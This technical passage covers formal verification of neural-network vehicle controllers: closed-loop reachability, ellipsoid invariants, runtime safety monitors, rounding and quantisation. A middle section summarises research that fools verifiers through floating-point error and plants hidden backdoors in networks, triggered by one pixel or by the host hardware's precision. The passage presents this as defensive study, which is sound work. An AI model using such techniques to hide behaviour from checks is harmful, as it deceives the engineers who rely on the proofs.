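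Their deeper objection is that perception has no specification to check, because nobody can write down every pixel pattern that shows a cyclist. They consider Reluplex promising where a precise specification exists, as it did for ACAS Xu thanks to the table. They expect that some planning software could qualify as well.

### Describing the world instead of the pixels

The objection about coverage still applies to pointwise robustness, which supports at most a narrow claim, for example that small amounts of sensor noise won't change the label of particular recorded images. Several benchmarks in the 2026 competition address the other objections, although their descriptions don't mention Khlaaf and Ryan.

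One approach replaces arbitrary pixel changes with physical changes such as camera movement. The benchmark with indoor objects tests whether a robot's camera can move or turn slightly without changing the label. alpha-beta-CROWN proved this for 93 of 100 queries. The movements are tiny, such as a shift of 0.01 mm or a turn of 0.00025 degrees. A car at 36 km/h travels 0.01 mm in a millionth of a second. The benchmark also gives each pixel a separate range, which allows many images that no camera position would produce.

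Another approach puts an image generator in front of the network. For the taxiing aircraft, the generator takes the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that represent variations in the surroundings. It produces a camera image, from which the controller calculates a steering command. The verifier treats the generator and controller as one network with four inputs, so engineers can state X in metres and degrees. The command must stay close to that of a simpler linear controller. Nine tools settled all 60 queries, 59 of them with proofs.

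A related benchmark comes close to a specification for perception. A generator network produces an image of a vehicle at a given distance ahead, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The estimate must stay within a margin of the true distance. The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN proved this for 8 of 21 queries and found counterexamples for 12.

This answers the claim that nobody can state a checkable requirement for perception, but only for images that the generator can produce. The proof doesn't cover fog or a cyclist with a trailer if the generator never learned to produce them. Someone still has to show empirically that the generated images represent what the real camera will capture. In the distance benchmark, the generator and the estimating network were also trained together, so the result may not carry over to a car's own perception system.

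Khlaaf and Ryan's hope for well-specified systems has more support. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft parts from sensor data. Under some of the requirements, the prediction must stay within an expected range for certain sensor readings. Seven tools settled all 62 queries.

Bounding the output of planners for road vehicles is still largely untested, and none of the benchmarks that the report describes is such a planner. A requirement such as "the planned path stays at least 1.5 metres from every object in the input" is easy to state, because the planner receives objects instead of pixels. But Autoware's Diffusion Planner runs parts of its network repeatedly to produce one trajectory, so a verifier would have to bound the whole sequence of runs.

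*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) reports more than a dozen verifiers that use VNN-LIB, the common format for properties. The first version of VNN-LIB couldn't express properties that involve several runs of a network, but version 2.0, released in 2026, can. Users can now require, for example, that a car never brakes less when an obstacle is closer.

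## Proving that the controlled vehicle stays safe

Suppose a car measures its distance e from the centre of the lane, in metres, and corrects it by moving sideways at u = −e metres per second. If the controller updates u every 0.1 seconds, the error shrinks to e + 0.1u = 0.9e by the next update, and the car settles in the centre. If the same code runs only every 2.5 seconds, the error becomes e + 2.5u = −1.5e. A car that starts 1 m to the left of the centre is 1.5 m to the right at the next update, 2.25 m to the left at the one after, and soon leaves its lane.

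The code is identical in both cases. It has no run-time errors, and its output lies between −1 and 1 whenever e does. The cases differ in the plant, which is the physical process under control. Here, the car moves a different distance between updates. A proof that the car stays in its lane has to cover both the controller and the plant, which together form the closed loop.

### An ellipse that the state cannot leave

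The state of a system is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment. For a drone hovering near a target, take the position error p and the speed v, in suitable units, and suppose that controller and drone together change them like this in every cycle:

```
new_p =  0.8*p + 0.5*v
new_v = -0.5*p + 0.8*v
```

The drone swings back and forth around the target, and the swings get smaller. A range analysis can't show this. If p and v both start in [−1, 1], its bound on their size grows to 1.3 after one cycle and 1.69 after two. But squaring the two lines and adding them gives new_p² + new_v² = 0.89(p² + v²). If the state starts inside the circle p² + v² ≤ 1, it stays there, so neither p nor v ever exceeds 1.

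Most systems need a stretched or tilted circle, given by xᵀPx ≤ 1, where x is the state as a column, xᵀ is the same numbers as a row, and P is a matrix of fixed numbers. This is an ellipse with two state variables and an ellipsoid with more. If one cycle turns x into Ax, the ellipsoid is an invariant whenever (Ax)ᵀP(Ax) ≤ xᵀPx for every x. A function like xᵀPx that never increases is called a Lyapunov function. For a stable linear loop, a suitable P always exists, and standard software can calculate it.

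### Carrying the proof into the code

Control engineers normally prove stability for the equations of the design. Feron and Roozbehani, in *Certifying controls and systems software*, argue that this isn't enough, because someone else often writes the code and certification agencies examine the code as well as the design. A program also passes through states that the design equations leave out:

```
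# p*p + v*v <= 1
old = p
p = 0.8*p + 0.5*v
v = -0.5*old + 0.8*v
# p*p + v*v <= 0.89
```

After the second assignment, `p` has its new value and `v` still has its old one. The method therefore attaches an ellipsoid to the program points before and after every instruction. Each instruction here multiplies the list of variables by a matrix T, and a simple formula computes the ellipsoid after the instruction from the one before. Some of these ellipsoids are flat. For example, `old = p` makes two variables equal, so all possible states lie in one plane. The proof is complete when the ellipsoid at the end of the loop fits inside the one at the start. A reviewer can check the proof one instruction at a time without understanding the whole program.

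Wang, Jobredeaux and colleagues automated this in *From Design to Implementation* (2013). An engineer draws the controller in Simulink, a graphical design tool, and adds a block containing P. A code generator then produces C code with the annotations, and Frama-C and a theorem prover check them. To show what happens with a faulty design, the team reversed the sign of one gain. The ellipsoid at the start of the cycle allowed the first state variable to reach 38.5, but the one calculated for the end allowed 57.9, so the final check failed. *Verifiable Control System Development for Gas Turbine Engines* (2013) applies the same approach to an engine controller.

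In these two examples, the proof covers only the controller. It shows that the controller's variables stay bounded if its inputs do, but this gives little information about where the vehicle goes. Feron and Alegre (2008), in *Control software analysis, part II*, had already included the plant by writing it as a second program. The plant program sends a measurement to the controller, which returns a command. A single ellipsoid contains the values of both programs' variables.

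Their controller also limits measurements to between −1 and 1, which is not a linear operation. They over-approximated this operation by letting the result be anything between 0.2 times the measurement and the measurement itself. This range contains the true value only when the measurement is between −5 and 5, so the proof holds only for starting states from which the measurement stays within those limits.

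### Rounding

These early proofs assume exact arithmetic, which Feron and Alegre themselves call "obviously false". Rounding can push the state slightly outside an ellipsoid when the exact result would lie on its boundary.

In the drone example, rounding errors are far too small to break the invariant. A state inside the circle of radius 1 moves to within √0.89, or about 0.943, of the centre, so rounding would have to shift it by more than 0.05 to push it outside the circle. Single-precision arithmetic on numbers of this size causes errors of around a ten-millionth. The margin is smaller for a loop whose swings shrink much more slowly.

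Khalife, Garoche and Farhood (2025), in *Formally Proving Invariant Systemic Properties of Control Programs Using Ghost Code*, turn this into a general method. They calculate a bound on the rounding error, then prove that the exact result lies in a slightly smaller ellipsoid, so the rounded result must lie in the original one. Only the controller's calculations need this correction, because the vehicle's physical position isn't rounded.

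The controller's C code also stays unchanged, because the model of the plant is in ghost code, statements inside comments that the verifier reads and the compiler ignores. One example is a hovercraft with four thrusters that follows a straight line at 1 m/s. The controller runs every 0.02 seconds, and the proof allows for outside forces and for measurement errors of up to 0.2 m in position and 1.5 degrees in heading. Frama-C's WP plug-in proved all 11 proof obligations.

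The model of the hovercraft is a close approximation only while the heading error stays below 30 degrees. The ellipsoid limits this error to 14.3 degrees, so the hovercraft stays in the range where the model is supposed to be accurate. But the model omits some small terms from the equations of motion, and Khalife and colleagues treat these as insignificant instead of bounding them. The limits on measurement noise are also assumptions, so the proof doesn't apply if the real positioning system is sometimes wrong by half a metre.

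### Following a neural network step by step

A trained network is not a linear formula, so the standard calculation of P no longer works. Most tools instead compute the reachable set, all the states the system can get into from given starting states. They usually over-approximate this set, one control step at a time.

The car in its lane shows the main difficulty. The error after the next update is e' = e + 0.1u. If e starts in [−1, 1], then u = −e also lies in [−1, 1]. If the tool keeps only these two ranges, it has to allow e = 1 and u = 1 at the same time, which gives e' in [−1.1, 1.1]. The range grows by 10% at every step and reaches ±2.59 after ten. If the tool also keeps the relation u = −e, it gets e' = 0.9e, which lies in [−0.9, 0.9], and after ten steps the range is about ±0.35.

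When a network replaces the formula, the relation is only approximate. Suppose a network verifier proves that u always lies within 0.05 of −e. Then e' lies within 0.005 of 0.9e, so the first step gives [−0.905, 0.905], and later steps shrink the range towards [−0.05, 0.05]. If the verifier proved only that u lies in [−1.05, 1.05], the computed range would grow. A closed-loop proof therefore requires information about how the output depends on the state, as well as how large the output can get.

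Relations between state variables matter too. The box around the drone's p and v grew to ±1.3 because the motion turns the box, and a new upright box around a turned one has to be larger. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) offer two modes for this reason in *Closing the Loop*. The faster one stores only a box after each step. The slower one bounds each later state by linear functions of the starting state, which preserves relations between variables and between steps. Their tool, CLIPPER, also puts linear bounds on the plant's equations, much as network verifiers do with a ReLU. It can then treat many steps of network and plant as one large calculation and split cases wherever the bounds are too loose.

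### What the tools can prove in 2026

The annual competition ARCH-COMP has a category for vehicles and other plants controlled by neural networks. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks. The plants obey differential equations. In most benchmarks, the network reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its output in between, so the tools also have to cover the motion between readings. The table shows some of the results.

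| System | State variables | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 s | proved by all four tools |
| Simple car driving to a target | 4 | 10 s | proved by three tools |
| Quadrotor climbing to a set height | 12 | 5 s | proved by two tools |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle | 4 | 6 s | proved by two tools, or by four after special training |
| Simple aircraft model | 12 | 2 s | unsafe: three tools found violations |
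| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 10 s | proved by one tool, from a smaller starting set |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | no proof for the full starting set |

In the cruise control benchmark, the car in front brakes suddenly. For the next five seconds, the car behind must keep a gap of at least 10 m plus the distance it travels in 1.4 seconds. The slowest tool took about three seconds to prove that it does.

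The quadrotor was much harder. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, needed 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach, which extends the network verifier alpha-beta-CROWN, had to divide the starting states into 1,024 parts and took 58 minutes. A third tool, JuliaReach, succeeded only after its developers made the starting ranges a hundred times narrower.

Smaller starting sets can make a result look better than it is. CORA's proof for the pole on a cart covers 40% of the original range in each of four dimensions, which is less than 3% of the original volume. This benchmark is difficult because the network acts every 0.02 seconds, and the analysis can lose a little precision at each of the 500 steps.

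Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty of verifying the docking spacecraft to its requirement, a speed limit that depends nonlinearly on the distance to the other spacecraft, but that can't be the whole explanation. CORA's reachable set grew uncontrollably even though the spacecraft flew stably in simulation, and JuliaReach proved the same requirement for half the range of starting speeds.

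Training can make a controller easier to verify. The robot benchmark has two networks of the same size, one trained in the ordinary way and the other on whole sets of nearby states. CORA took 412 seconds for the first and 2.3 seconds for the second.

In VerticalCAS, a benchmark related to the ACAS Xu networks, a network advises a pilot every second to climb, descend or do neither. The aircraft must stay more than 100 feet above or below an intruder for ten seconds. Checking one advisory at a time can't show whether it does, because the separation depends on the whole sequence of advisories and on how the pilot responds. Assuming the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations, the tools proved two of the four starting climb rates safe and found violations for the other two. Only one starting rate was safe when the pilot made the worst permitted choice.

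Assumptions about timing can also change the result. The tool immrax assumes that the network reacts continuously instead of at fixed intervals. For a pendulum whose controller is supposed to act every 0.05 seconds, immrax found a violation where the other three tools proved safety. Each result is correct for the system that the tool analyzed, but a proof that assumes fixed intervals doesn't apply to a vehicle whose software misses its deadlines.

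The competition's networks have at most about a thousand neurons, and the set of solved problems has barely changed since 2025. Akinwande and colleagues ran CLIPPER on the 2025 benchmarks and proved six of the eight instances whose requirement holds. CLIPPER took half a second on cruise control, while CORA took 60 seconds under the same conditions. However, these tests replaced continuous motion with fixed time steps, so they don't cover what happens between steps. No tool in the comparison could solve the quadrotor or docking spacecraft benchmarks.

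### Certificates without a time limit

A reachable set computed for five seconds doesn't cover the sixth. But if the set after a few steps fits inside the starting set, as [−0.905, 0.905] fits inside [−1, 1], the same argument can be repeated indefinitely, and the proof holds for as long as the assumptions do. In larger systems this often fails because the computed set has become too wide to fit inside the starting set.

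A barrier certificate avoids computing the sets. It is a function B of the state that satisfies three conditions:

- B is at most 0 in every starting state.
- B is above 0 in every unsafe state.
- If B is at most 0 now, it is still at most 0 after the next step.

Suppose the car starts within 0.5 m of the centre and is unsafe beyond 1.5 m. Then B = e² − 1 works for the imperfect network described earlier. B is negative at the start and positive in the unsafe region. If e lies in [−1, 1], the next error lies in [−0.905, 0.905], so B stays below 0. An ellipsoid is the special case B = xᵀPx − 1.

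Researchers may not know a suitable formula for a nonlinear vehicle. They can then train a second network to serve as B, or as a Lyapunov function if they also want to show that the vehicle approaches its target. Training only makes the conditions hold at the sampled states, so a verifier has to check them throughout the region. If it finds a counterexample, the researchers add it to the training data and try again. A sound verifier rejects functions that don't meet the conditions, just as it rejects incorrect invariants from a language model.

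The check now involves the controller, the plant and the certificate together. It also has to cover every state where B is at most 0, including many that the vehicle may never visit, and the number of cases can grow very quickly with the number of state variables. Lyapunov functions are also harder to check close to the target, where they decrease so little that even small approximation errors hide the decrease. A common compromise is to leave out a small region around the target and prove only that the vehicle reaches that region.

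### Putting a camera in the loop

In all these examples, the controller receives the state itself or a measurement with a stated error. The controller of a car with a camera receives an image instead, and no equation describes exactly which images a street can produce.

The simplest solution is to assume a limit on the perception error. If the car estimates its distance from the lane centre to within 0.2 m, then u = −(e + d), where d lies in [−0.2, 0.2]. The next error is 0.9e − 0.1d, so its size is at most 0.9 times that of the old error plus 0.02 m, and the car settles to within 0.2 m of the centre. This is a valid proof about the controller and the plant, but it doesn't show that d stays within the assumed limit. Even if thousands of test images support that limit, low sun on a wet road may still produce an error of a metre. The limit also doesn't cover a cyclist the camera misses completely,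 because there is no estimate to compare with the cyclist's true position.

Engineers can sometimes derive the limit. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) describes a perception system whose network parameters come from the geometry of the camera and the object, not from training data. Engineers can therefore calculate a certified bound on the error in the object's estimated position and orientation. The bound depends on the geometric model being right. According to *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025), bounds based on geometry work well for runways and marked lanes but poorly in unstructured surroundings.

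Another solution is to replace the camera with an image generator, as in the taxiing aircraft benchmark, and add the plant so that a tool can analyse the whole closed loop. Many earlier studies used generators that take random numbers as an extra input to vary the image. A proof can cover a range of these numbers, but nobody can say which weather or lighting that range represents.

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) trains an image generator whose extra inputs are physical quantities, such as the lighting. A proof over a range of these inputs covers the corresponding range of conditions, at least as the generator renders them. The verification method divides the starting states into cells, uses simulation to look for an unsafe run in each cell, then tries to prove the remaining cells safe.

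On an emergency braking task with greyscale images and an older generator, an earlier verifier left 38% of the state space undecided, while the new method decided all of it. With colour images and the new generator, the new method decided over 80%. These figures include cells where the car turned out to be unsafe, so they measure how much of the state space the method can decide, not how safe the car is.

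The generated images also have to match real ones. The team compared its generator with images it had not seen in training, but a good match on those doesn't guarantee a small error on every other image. The training images came from a simulator, so the generator imitates the simulator's version of a street, and there is no proof that the generator matches the simulator or that the simulator matches a real street.

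### A monitor that can override the controller

Engineers can avoid much of this difficulty by leaving the complex controller unproven and adding a small monitor. The monitor checks each command and switches to a simple backup, such as full braking, before the situation becomes dangerous. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend considering such monitors to reduce the trust needed in learned components. openpilot's panda, a small device that limits which commands reach the car, follows a similar idea.

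Suppose a learned planner drives a car towards a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s, and a backup controller can brake at 6 m/s². The car needs 20²/(2 × 6) = 33.3 m to stop. An obvious rule is to check the gap every 0.1 seconds and let the planner keep driving if the gap is at least the stopping distance.

This rule is unsafe. Suppose the gap is 33.4 m and the planner accelerates at 3 m/s² until the next check. The car is then travelling at 20.3 m/s with 31.4 m left, but it needs 34.3 m. Even with full braking, it hits the obstacle at about 21 km/h. The monitor has to look one cycle ahead:

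```
next_speed = speed + 3*0.1
next_gap = gap - speed*0.1 - 0.5*3*0.1*0.1
if next_gap >= next_speed*next_speed / (2*6):
    use_planner()
else:
    brake()
```

At 20 m/s, this version takes over when the gap falls below about 36.4 m. To prove it correct, call a state recoverable if the gap is at least the stopping distance. The proof has two parts:

- If the rule allows the planner to drive, the next state is recoverable whatever the planner does, provided it can't accelerate at more than 3 m/s².
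- If the state is recoverable and the car brakes, the next state is also recoverable, because braking shortens the stopping distance by at least as much as the gap.

A car that starts in a recoverable state therefore stays in one. The proof does not depend on the planner's weights, so developers can retrain the planner without redoing the proof.

The monitor's own code must be free of run-time errors, match the rule and finish on time, which earlier methods can establish for a program this small. The direction of the comparison matters if `gap` is NaN. The test is then false and the car brakes, but if the programmer had written "if the gap is too small, brake", that test would also be false and the planner would stay in control. The planner must also be unable to bypass the monitor or overwrite its memory, which is hard to guarantee if both share one address space, as PX4's modules do.

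The proof of the switching rule relies on assumptions about the car and the obstacle that may not hold. On ice the car might brake at only 1 m/s², and the monitor would then have to act at 208 m instead of 36.4 m. The brakes' response time also adds to the 0.1 seconds. The obstacle may move, so the rule needs a limit on how fast another road user can approach or cut in. The backup action must also be safe. Braking is usually safe for a car, but a fixed-wing drone that stops in the air will fall.

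The remaining assumptions concern the sensors. If they can overstate the gap by 1 m and understate the speed by 0.5 m/s, the monitor has to take over at a measured gap of 39.1 m when the measured speed is 20 m/s. Static analysis can prove that the code includes these margins, but the error limits have to come from sensor tests. A monitor that relies on the planner's perception network will miss any cyclist that the network misses. A separate radar or lidar helps, but Bloomfield and colleagues warn against assuming that different components fail independently. Heavy rain can degrade a camera and a lidar at the same time, and only measurements can show how often both miss the same obstacle.

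## From the verified network to the program that runs

A network verifier proves something about the mathematical function that a set of weights defines. The vehicle runs a program that computes this function approximately. Suppose engineers train a braking network in Python and export it to ONNX, a common file format for networks. They then quantise it, which means storing its numbers with fewer digits, and compile it for the vehicle's processor. Every step can go wrong:

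| Step | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Training code | A bug produces bad weights. |
| Export format | ONNX leaves details open, such as the order of additions. |
| Quantisation | The shortened weights define a different function. |
| Compiler | Optimisation reorders or merges operations. |
| Numerical library | Two libraries give slightly different values for functions such as tanh. |
| Processor | The chip uses a shorter number format or treats tiny numbers as zero. |

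A bug in the training code can't invalidate a proof, because the verifier checks the trained weights themselves. It can still make the network worse in ways that the proved property doesn't cover. Changes made after verification can invalidate the proof, since the vehicle may then compute a different function from the one the verifier checked. If engineers quantise a network after the proof, they have to repeat the proof or bound how much the quantised network's outputs can differ from the original's.

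Compilers can also remove a safeguard in the code around the network. Many C compilers have a "fast math" option that lets them reorder additions and assume that NaN never occurs. With this option on, the compiler may delete a programmer's test for NaN.

### The code around YOLO

Khlaaf and Ryan chose to analyze YOLO because its source code is public and partners in their project had used it in an early prototype of a golf buggy's speed control. They ran Polyspace Bug Finder, which isn't guaranteed to find every error, on the detection program, the training code, and third-party code for graphics processors and webcams.

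The code makes many calls to `free`, the C function that releases memory, without checking that they are valid, which might cause it to load wrong weights. The code also broke a mandatory MISRA rule in a way that might let a corrupted configuration file crash YOLO. Khlaaf and Ryan suggest that another program check whether YOLO is still running and put the vehicle in a safe state if it isn't.

The possible data race, in code for a webcam demonstration, is harder to guard against because nothing crashes. If it corrupts an image, YOLO could miss an object or detect one that doesn't exist. Whether the vehicle then does something dangerous may depend on how often the same failure repeats in successive images.

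In ordinary code, an engineer can usually see what an array is for and judge what happens if one entry is wrong. This is harder in a network, where the entry is one of perhaps millions of numbers in a series of matrix multiplications. Suppose a bug raises one neuron's sum by 2. If the sum was −3, it becomes −1, the ReLU still returns 0, and nothing changes. If the sum for the next image was −1, the ReLU returns 1 instead of 0, and whether the label changes depends on all the weights that follow. Testers could therefore see correct labels on thousands of images despite the bug.

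Khlaaf and Ryan didn't show that any of the reported faults changed a detection. They next planned a manual review to find out which key functions the bugs affect.

### Adding in a different order

Even a program without bugs rounds its results. Single precision can't represent 16,777,217, so the order of additions matters:

| Calculation | Result | Range with safe rounding |
|---|---|---|
| (16,777,216 + 1) + 1 | 16,777,216 | 16,777,216 to 16,777,220 |
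| (1 + 1) + 16,777,216 | 16,777,218 | exactly 16,777,218 |

In the first row, each 1 disappears as soon as the program adds it. In the second, the program first adds the two 1s to get 2, and the result is exact. Slides by the car parts company Continental (2026) give the same example in double precision.

The last column shows why careful rounding inside the verifier isn't enough. Suppose the verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, but adds in the second order. Both bounds come out as 16,777,218. If the vehicle's program adds in the first order, it gets 16,777,216, which is outside the proved range. Graphics processors often split a long sum among many threads, so their order can easily differ from the verifier's.

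*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) explains that rounding matters both in the network's program and in the verifier's own calculations. Murray lists many verifiers that assume exact arithmetic in both, including alpha-beta-CROWN and CORA, so their proofs apply to an idealised network without rounding.

The error does have a limit. If a program adds n numbers one after another, the standard bound, which *TAO* (2025) derives, is:

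```
error ≤ (n-1)*u / (1 - (n-1)*u) * (sum of the absolute values)
```

Here u is the largest relative error of one operation, which is 2⁻²⁴ in single precision. For 3,072 numbers, the number of colour values in a 32-by-32-pixel photograph, the error is at most 0.018% of the sum of the absolute values. In half precision, u is 2⁻¹¹, so (n−1)u is about 1.5. The formula holds only when (n−1)u is below 1, so it gives no bound in this case.

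The sum of the absolute values can also be far larger than the result. Near one million, neighbouring single-precision numbers are 0.0625 apart. Adding a million to 0.37 or to 0.40 gives 1,000,000.375 in both cases, and subtracting the million leaves 0.375. A network that does this internally gives the same output for both inputs.

### Making verifiers give wrong answers

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for images on which a proof of robustness was false. They used MIPVerify, a verifier that in theory always finds either a proof or a counterexample. They darkened a test image until the proof only just succeeded, then used the verifier to find the permitted variation that came closest to changing the label. Finally, they made tiny random changes to this variation, within the permitted limits, until the real program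 gave a different label.

The attack succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. The test used 32 images from each of two collections and five ways of computing the same network in the PyTorch library. One method, which saves time by rearranging the arithmetic, has larger rounding errors, and the attack succeeded in 32 of its 64 cases. For the other four methods together, it succeeded in 50 of 256.

The verifier can only just prove robustness for these images, so the success rate is weak evidence about ordinary images. Because CROWN over-approximates, it couldn't prove robustness for any of the darkened images of handwritten digits, and so gave no false proofs for them. But when Jia and Rinard designed the network as well as the input, they made CROWN give a false proof for all five methods.

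A designer can produce much larger errors. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) describes a small network in which one neuron computes w − w + 1, where w is at least 2⁵⁴, about 18 quadrillion. The network's program cancels the two large numbers first and gets 1. The solver inside MIPVerify may add the 1 to a large number first, lose it to rounding and get 0. It then overlooks a range of inputs that the network labels differently. With each of three solvers, MIPVerify gave the wrong answer for all 8,500 settings that the team tried.

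An inspector would notice a weight of 18 quadrillion, so the team spread it over many layers. With 20 layers, the weights only have to average about 6.5, because 6.5²⁰ is about 18 quadrillion. The team added such a network to one that reads handwritten digits. The combined network passed verification exactly as the original had, but if the top left pixel was slightly bright, the hidden part could trigger any behaviour the designer wanted. That pixel is black in every image of the standard collection, so ordinary tests would not reveal the hidden part.

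According to Murray, Szász and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors that are triggered by the computer running the network instead of by the image. The calculation 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision, so a network that contains it can behave properly on a test computer and differently in the vehicle.

A carmaker that trains its own networks has little reason to fear such attacks, but one that buys networks from a supplier might. Zombori and colleagues found that very small changes to the weights defeat their attack, probably because the large numbers no longer cancel exactly, but they expect that other attacks are possible. Jia and Rinard reject the idea of proving robustness for slightly larger changes to the input than necessary, because nobody has shown how large the safety margin would have to be.

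### Proofs that allow for rounding

Murray measured how much rounding matters in ordinary networks, using a certifier whose own calculations are exact. A simple search found false certificates for three single-precision networks, but only for changes to the input of up to about two millionths, far below the usual limits of 0.141 to 0.3. In half precision, the changes reached 0.009. At the usual limits, Murray found no false certificate for any ordinary test image in single precision.

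Murray then modified the networks by adding a million or more to each neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracting it again in the output layer. The digit network's accuracy barely changed, from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images. For 24 of those, Murray found a permitted variation that got a different label, so their certificates were false. The same change produced 204 false certificates for pictures of clothing and 370 for small photographs, or 7.9% of all certificates for the photograph network.

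The certifier uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit L on how fast the network's output can change. Suppose the winning label leads another by 0.8, L is 2, and the input may change by 0.3. The lead can then fall by at most 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, so the label stays the same in exact arithmetic. No Lipschitz constant can cover rounding, because two almost identical inputs may round in different directions. Murray therefore calculates the largest possible rounding error separately, for the original input and for every permitted variation. The remaining lead of 0.2 is enough if these errors add up to 0.05, but if they add up to 0.5, the new certifier does not certify the label.

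The certifier certifies no images for the modified networks. For ordinary networks in single precision, the extra caution usually has little effect on the share of images that the network labels correctly and the certifier can certify. That share falls from 95.4% to 95.2% for digit images, but from 36.0% to 17.0% for small photographs. Measuring the real rounding errors before deployment raises the figure for photographs to 27.5%. GPUPoly, an existing verifier for graphics processors, proved almost nothing in its single-precision mode on four of the five networks that Murray compared.

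Murray checked the mathematics with a proof assistant, but the certifier is an unverified Python program. It handles only fully connected ReLU networks and doesn't cover the special routines that many graphics processors use. In slides from February 2026, Continental announced a different verifier, then unpublished, that allows for changes in the order of additions.

### Quantised networks

Quantisation typically replaces 32-bit floating-point weights with signed 8-bit integers and a common scale. With a scale of 0.02, a weight of 0.373 becomes 19, which stands for 0.38. The largest signed 8-bit integer is 127, so a weight of 3 doesn't fit and becomes 2.54.

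These changes are much larger than ordinary rounding errors. Even if every weight fits, each can change by up to 0.01, so the weighted sum in a neuron with 100 inputs between −1 and 1 can change by up to 1. A proof about the original network applies to the changed one only if its margin is large enough to cover the combined effect of all the changes.

A quantised network can be easier to reason about exactly, because integer additions give the same result in any order as long as nothing overflows. If the weights and inputs are both signed 8-bit integers, each product is at most 128 × 128 = 16,384, so 100 products add up to at most 1.64 million. A range analysis can easily show that this sum fits into 32 bits.

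Jia and Rinard describe a similar method for hardware that calculates in floating point. Suppose the weights and inputs make every exact result a multiple of 0.01. If the program's error is always below 0.005, the program can round each result to the nearest multiple and get the exact answer. The verifier and the vehicle then compute the same results, whatever the order of additions.

A network can still lack robustness, and proofs about it can still be difficult, even when the verified network and the program that runs use the same arithmetic. The competition's binarised traffic sign networks, an extreme form of quantised network, were an example.

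### Networks as C code

Engineers can also turn the network into C and analyse the C code. The tools onnx2c and keras2c produce complete C programs, as *Automated Repair of AI Code with Large Language Models and Formal Verification* (2024) explains. The C code specifies the order of additions, which ONNX leaves unspecified.

An ordinary software verifier can then detect errors that a network verifier misses. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* gives the example of SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of ReLU:

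```
softsign(x) = x / (abs(x) + 1)
```

In exact arithmetic, increasing a positive x never decreases x/(1 + x). In single precision, however, an x of 15 gives 0.9375, while 15.00000286 gives 0.93749994. Adding 1 to the larger input takes the denominator above 16, where representable numbers are further apart, and the program rounds the denominator up, which makes the result too small.

Unfortunately, the verifiers are not ready for whole networks. The first version of the test collection, *NeuroCodeBench* (2023), found that they couldn't give correct answers for most properties. For the second version, eight verifiers had 15 minutes for each of the 912 problems. On average, they answered 11% correctly and 3% wrongly, and gave no answer to the rest. These are the four with the most correct answers:

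| Verifier | Correct | False counterexample | False proof | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 | 853 |

PeSCo's ten false proofs are the most worrying, because an engineer might rely on them. Part of the difficulty comes from functions such as tanh, whose exact results depend on the mathematical library. Giving the verifiers the library's source code removed most of the wrong answers from CBMC and Pinaka. But the tools then had more code to analyse, and ESBMC solved fewer problems.

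Size is the larger obstacle. The average verifier solved 42% of the problems about single layers, but none solved any of the 35 about networks for tasks such as steering a robot or keeping an aircraft from hitting the ground. These networks have only two or three layers of at most 64 neurons. Progress since then has been uneven. ESBMC's 2025 version gave 231 correct answers and ten wrong ones, while the 2026 version gave 114 correct answers and no wrong ones.

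Some of the problems came from the annual competition for network verifiers, which assumes exact arithmetic. For two of 208 competition properties with known counterexamples, the counterexamples no longer worked after the team translated the networks into C, even though nobody had designed these networks to cause such failures.

For now, it is more practical to divide the work. A network verifier can handle the weights, a separate calculation can bound the rounding errors, and a sound C analyser can check the generated code for run-time errors. Generated code suits this last step because its loops have fixed lengths and it can store everything in fixed arrays. The French aerospace laboratory ONERA developed the code generator ACETONE for certified aircraft systems with this predictability in mind, so that engineers can also bound the running time. Someone still has to show that the generator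 translates the network correctly.

### Python training code

Developers write most training code in Python. Bloomfield and colleagues judged in 2020 that static analysis and verification techniques for Python were "almost non-existent". A Python variable can hold a number and later a list, so a static analysis tool often can't determine which function a call will run, and therefore can't build a reliable control-flow graph.

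Their verdict was somewhat too harsh even then. Nagini, from ETH Zurich, could already prove contracts for Python programs with type annotations. Mopsa, an open-source analyser developed mainly in Paris, applies sound abstract interpretation to a large part of Python. But a training script runs mostly inside libraries such as PyTorch, whose core is C++ and GPU code, so a sound analyser needs a model of every library function the script calls. Ordinary type checkers such as mypy are much more common, but they are not sound.

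Bloomfield and colleagues also state that Python prevents overflow. This is true of Python's own integers, but not of the arrays that machine learning relies on. If a script stores image brightness in an 8-bit NumPy array and adds 100 to a value of 200, the result is 44.

Some tools look for errors in the shapes of tensors, the arrays of numbers that networks process. A tensor's shape is the list of its dimensions, and the rules for combining shapes resemble those for physical units. A script can multiply a 32 × 100 matrix by a 100 × 10 matrix because the inner dimensions match, and the result is 32 × 10. PyTea, from Seoul National University, follows the possible paths through a PyTorch script, collects the shape requirements of each operation and checks them with a solver. This can catch a mistake that would otherwise stop a training run after hours.

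Some shape errors don't stop the program. Suppose a network predicts the distances of 32 obstacles as a list of 32 numbers, and the script stores the true distances as a 32 × 1 matrix. If the script subtracts one from the other, PyTorch pairs every prediction with every true distance and returns 1,024 differences without raising an error. Training the network to minimize the squares of these differences teaches it to predict the average distance for every obstacle. A checker that looks only for operations PyTorch rejects will miss this bug, but a checker can find it if the programmer declares that the result should contain 32 numbers.

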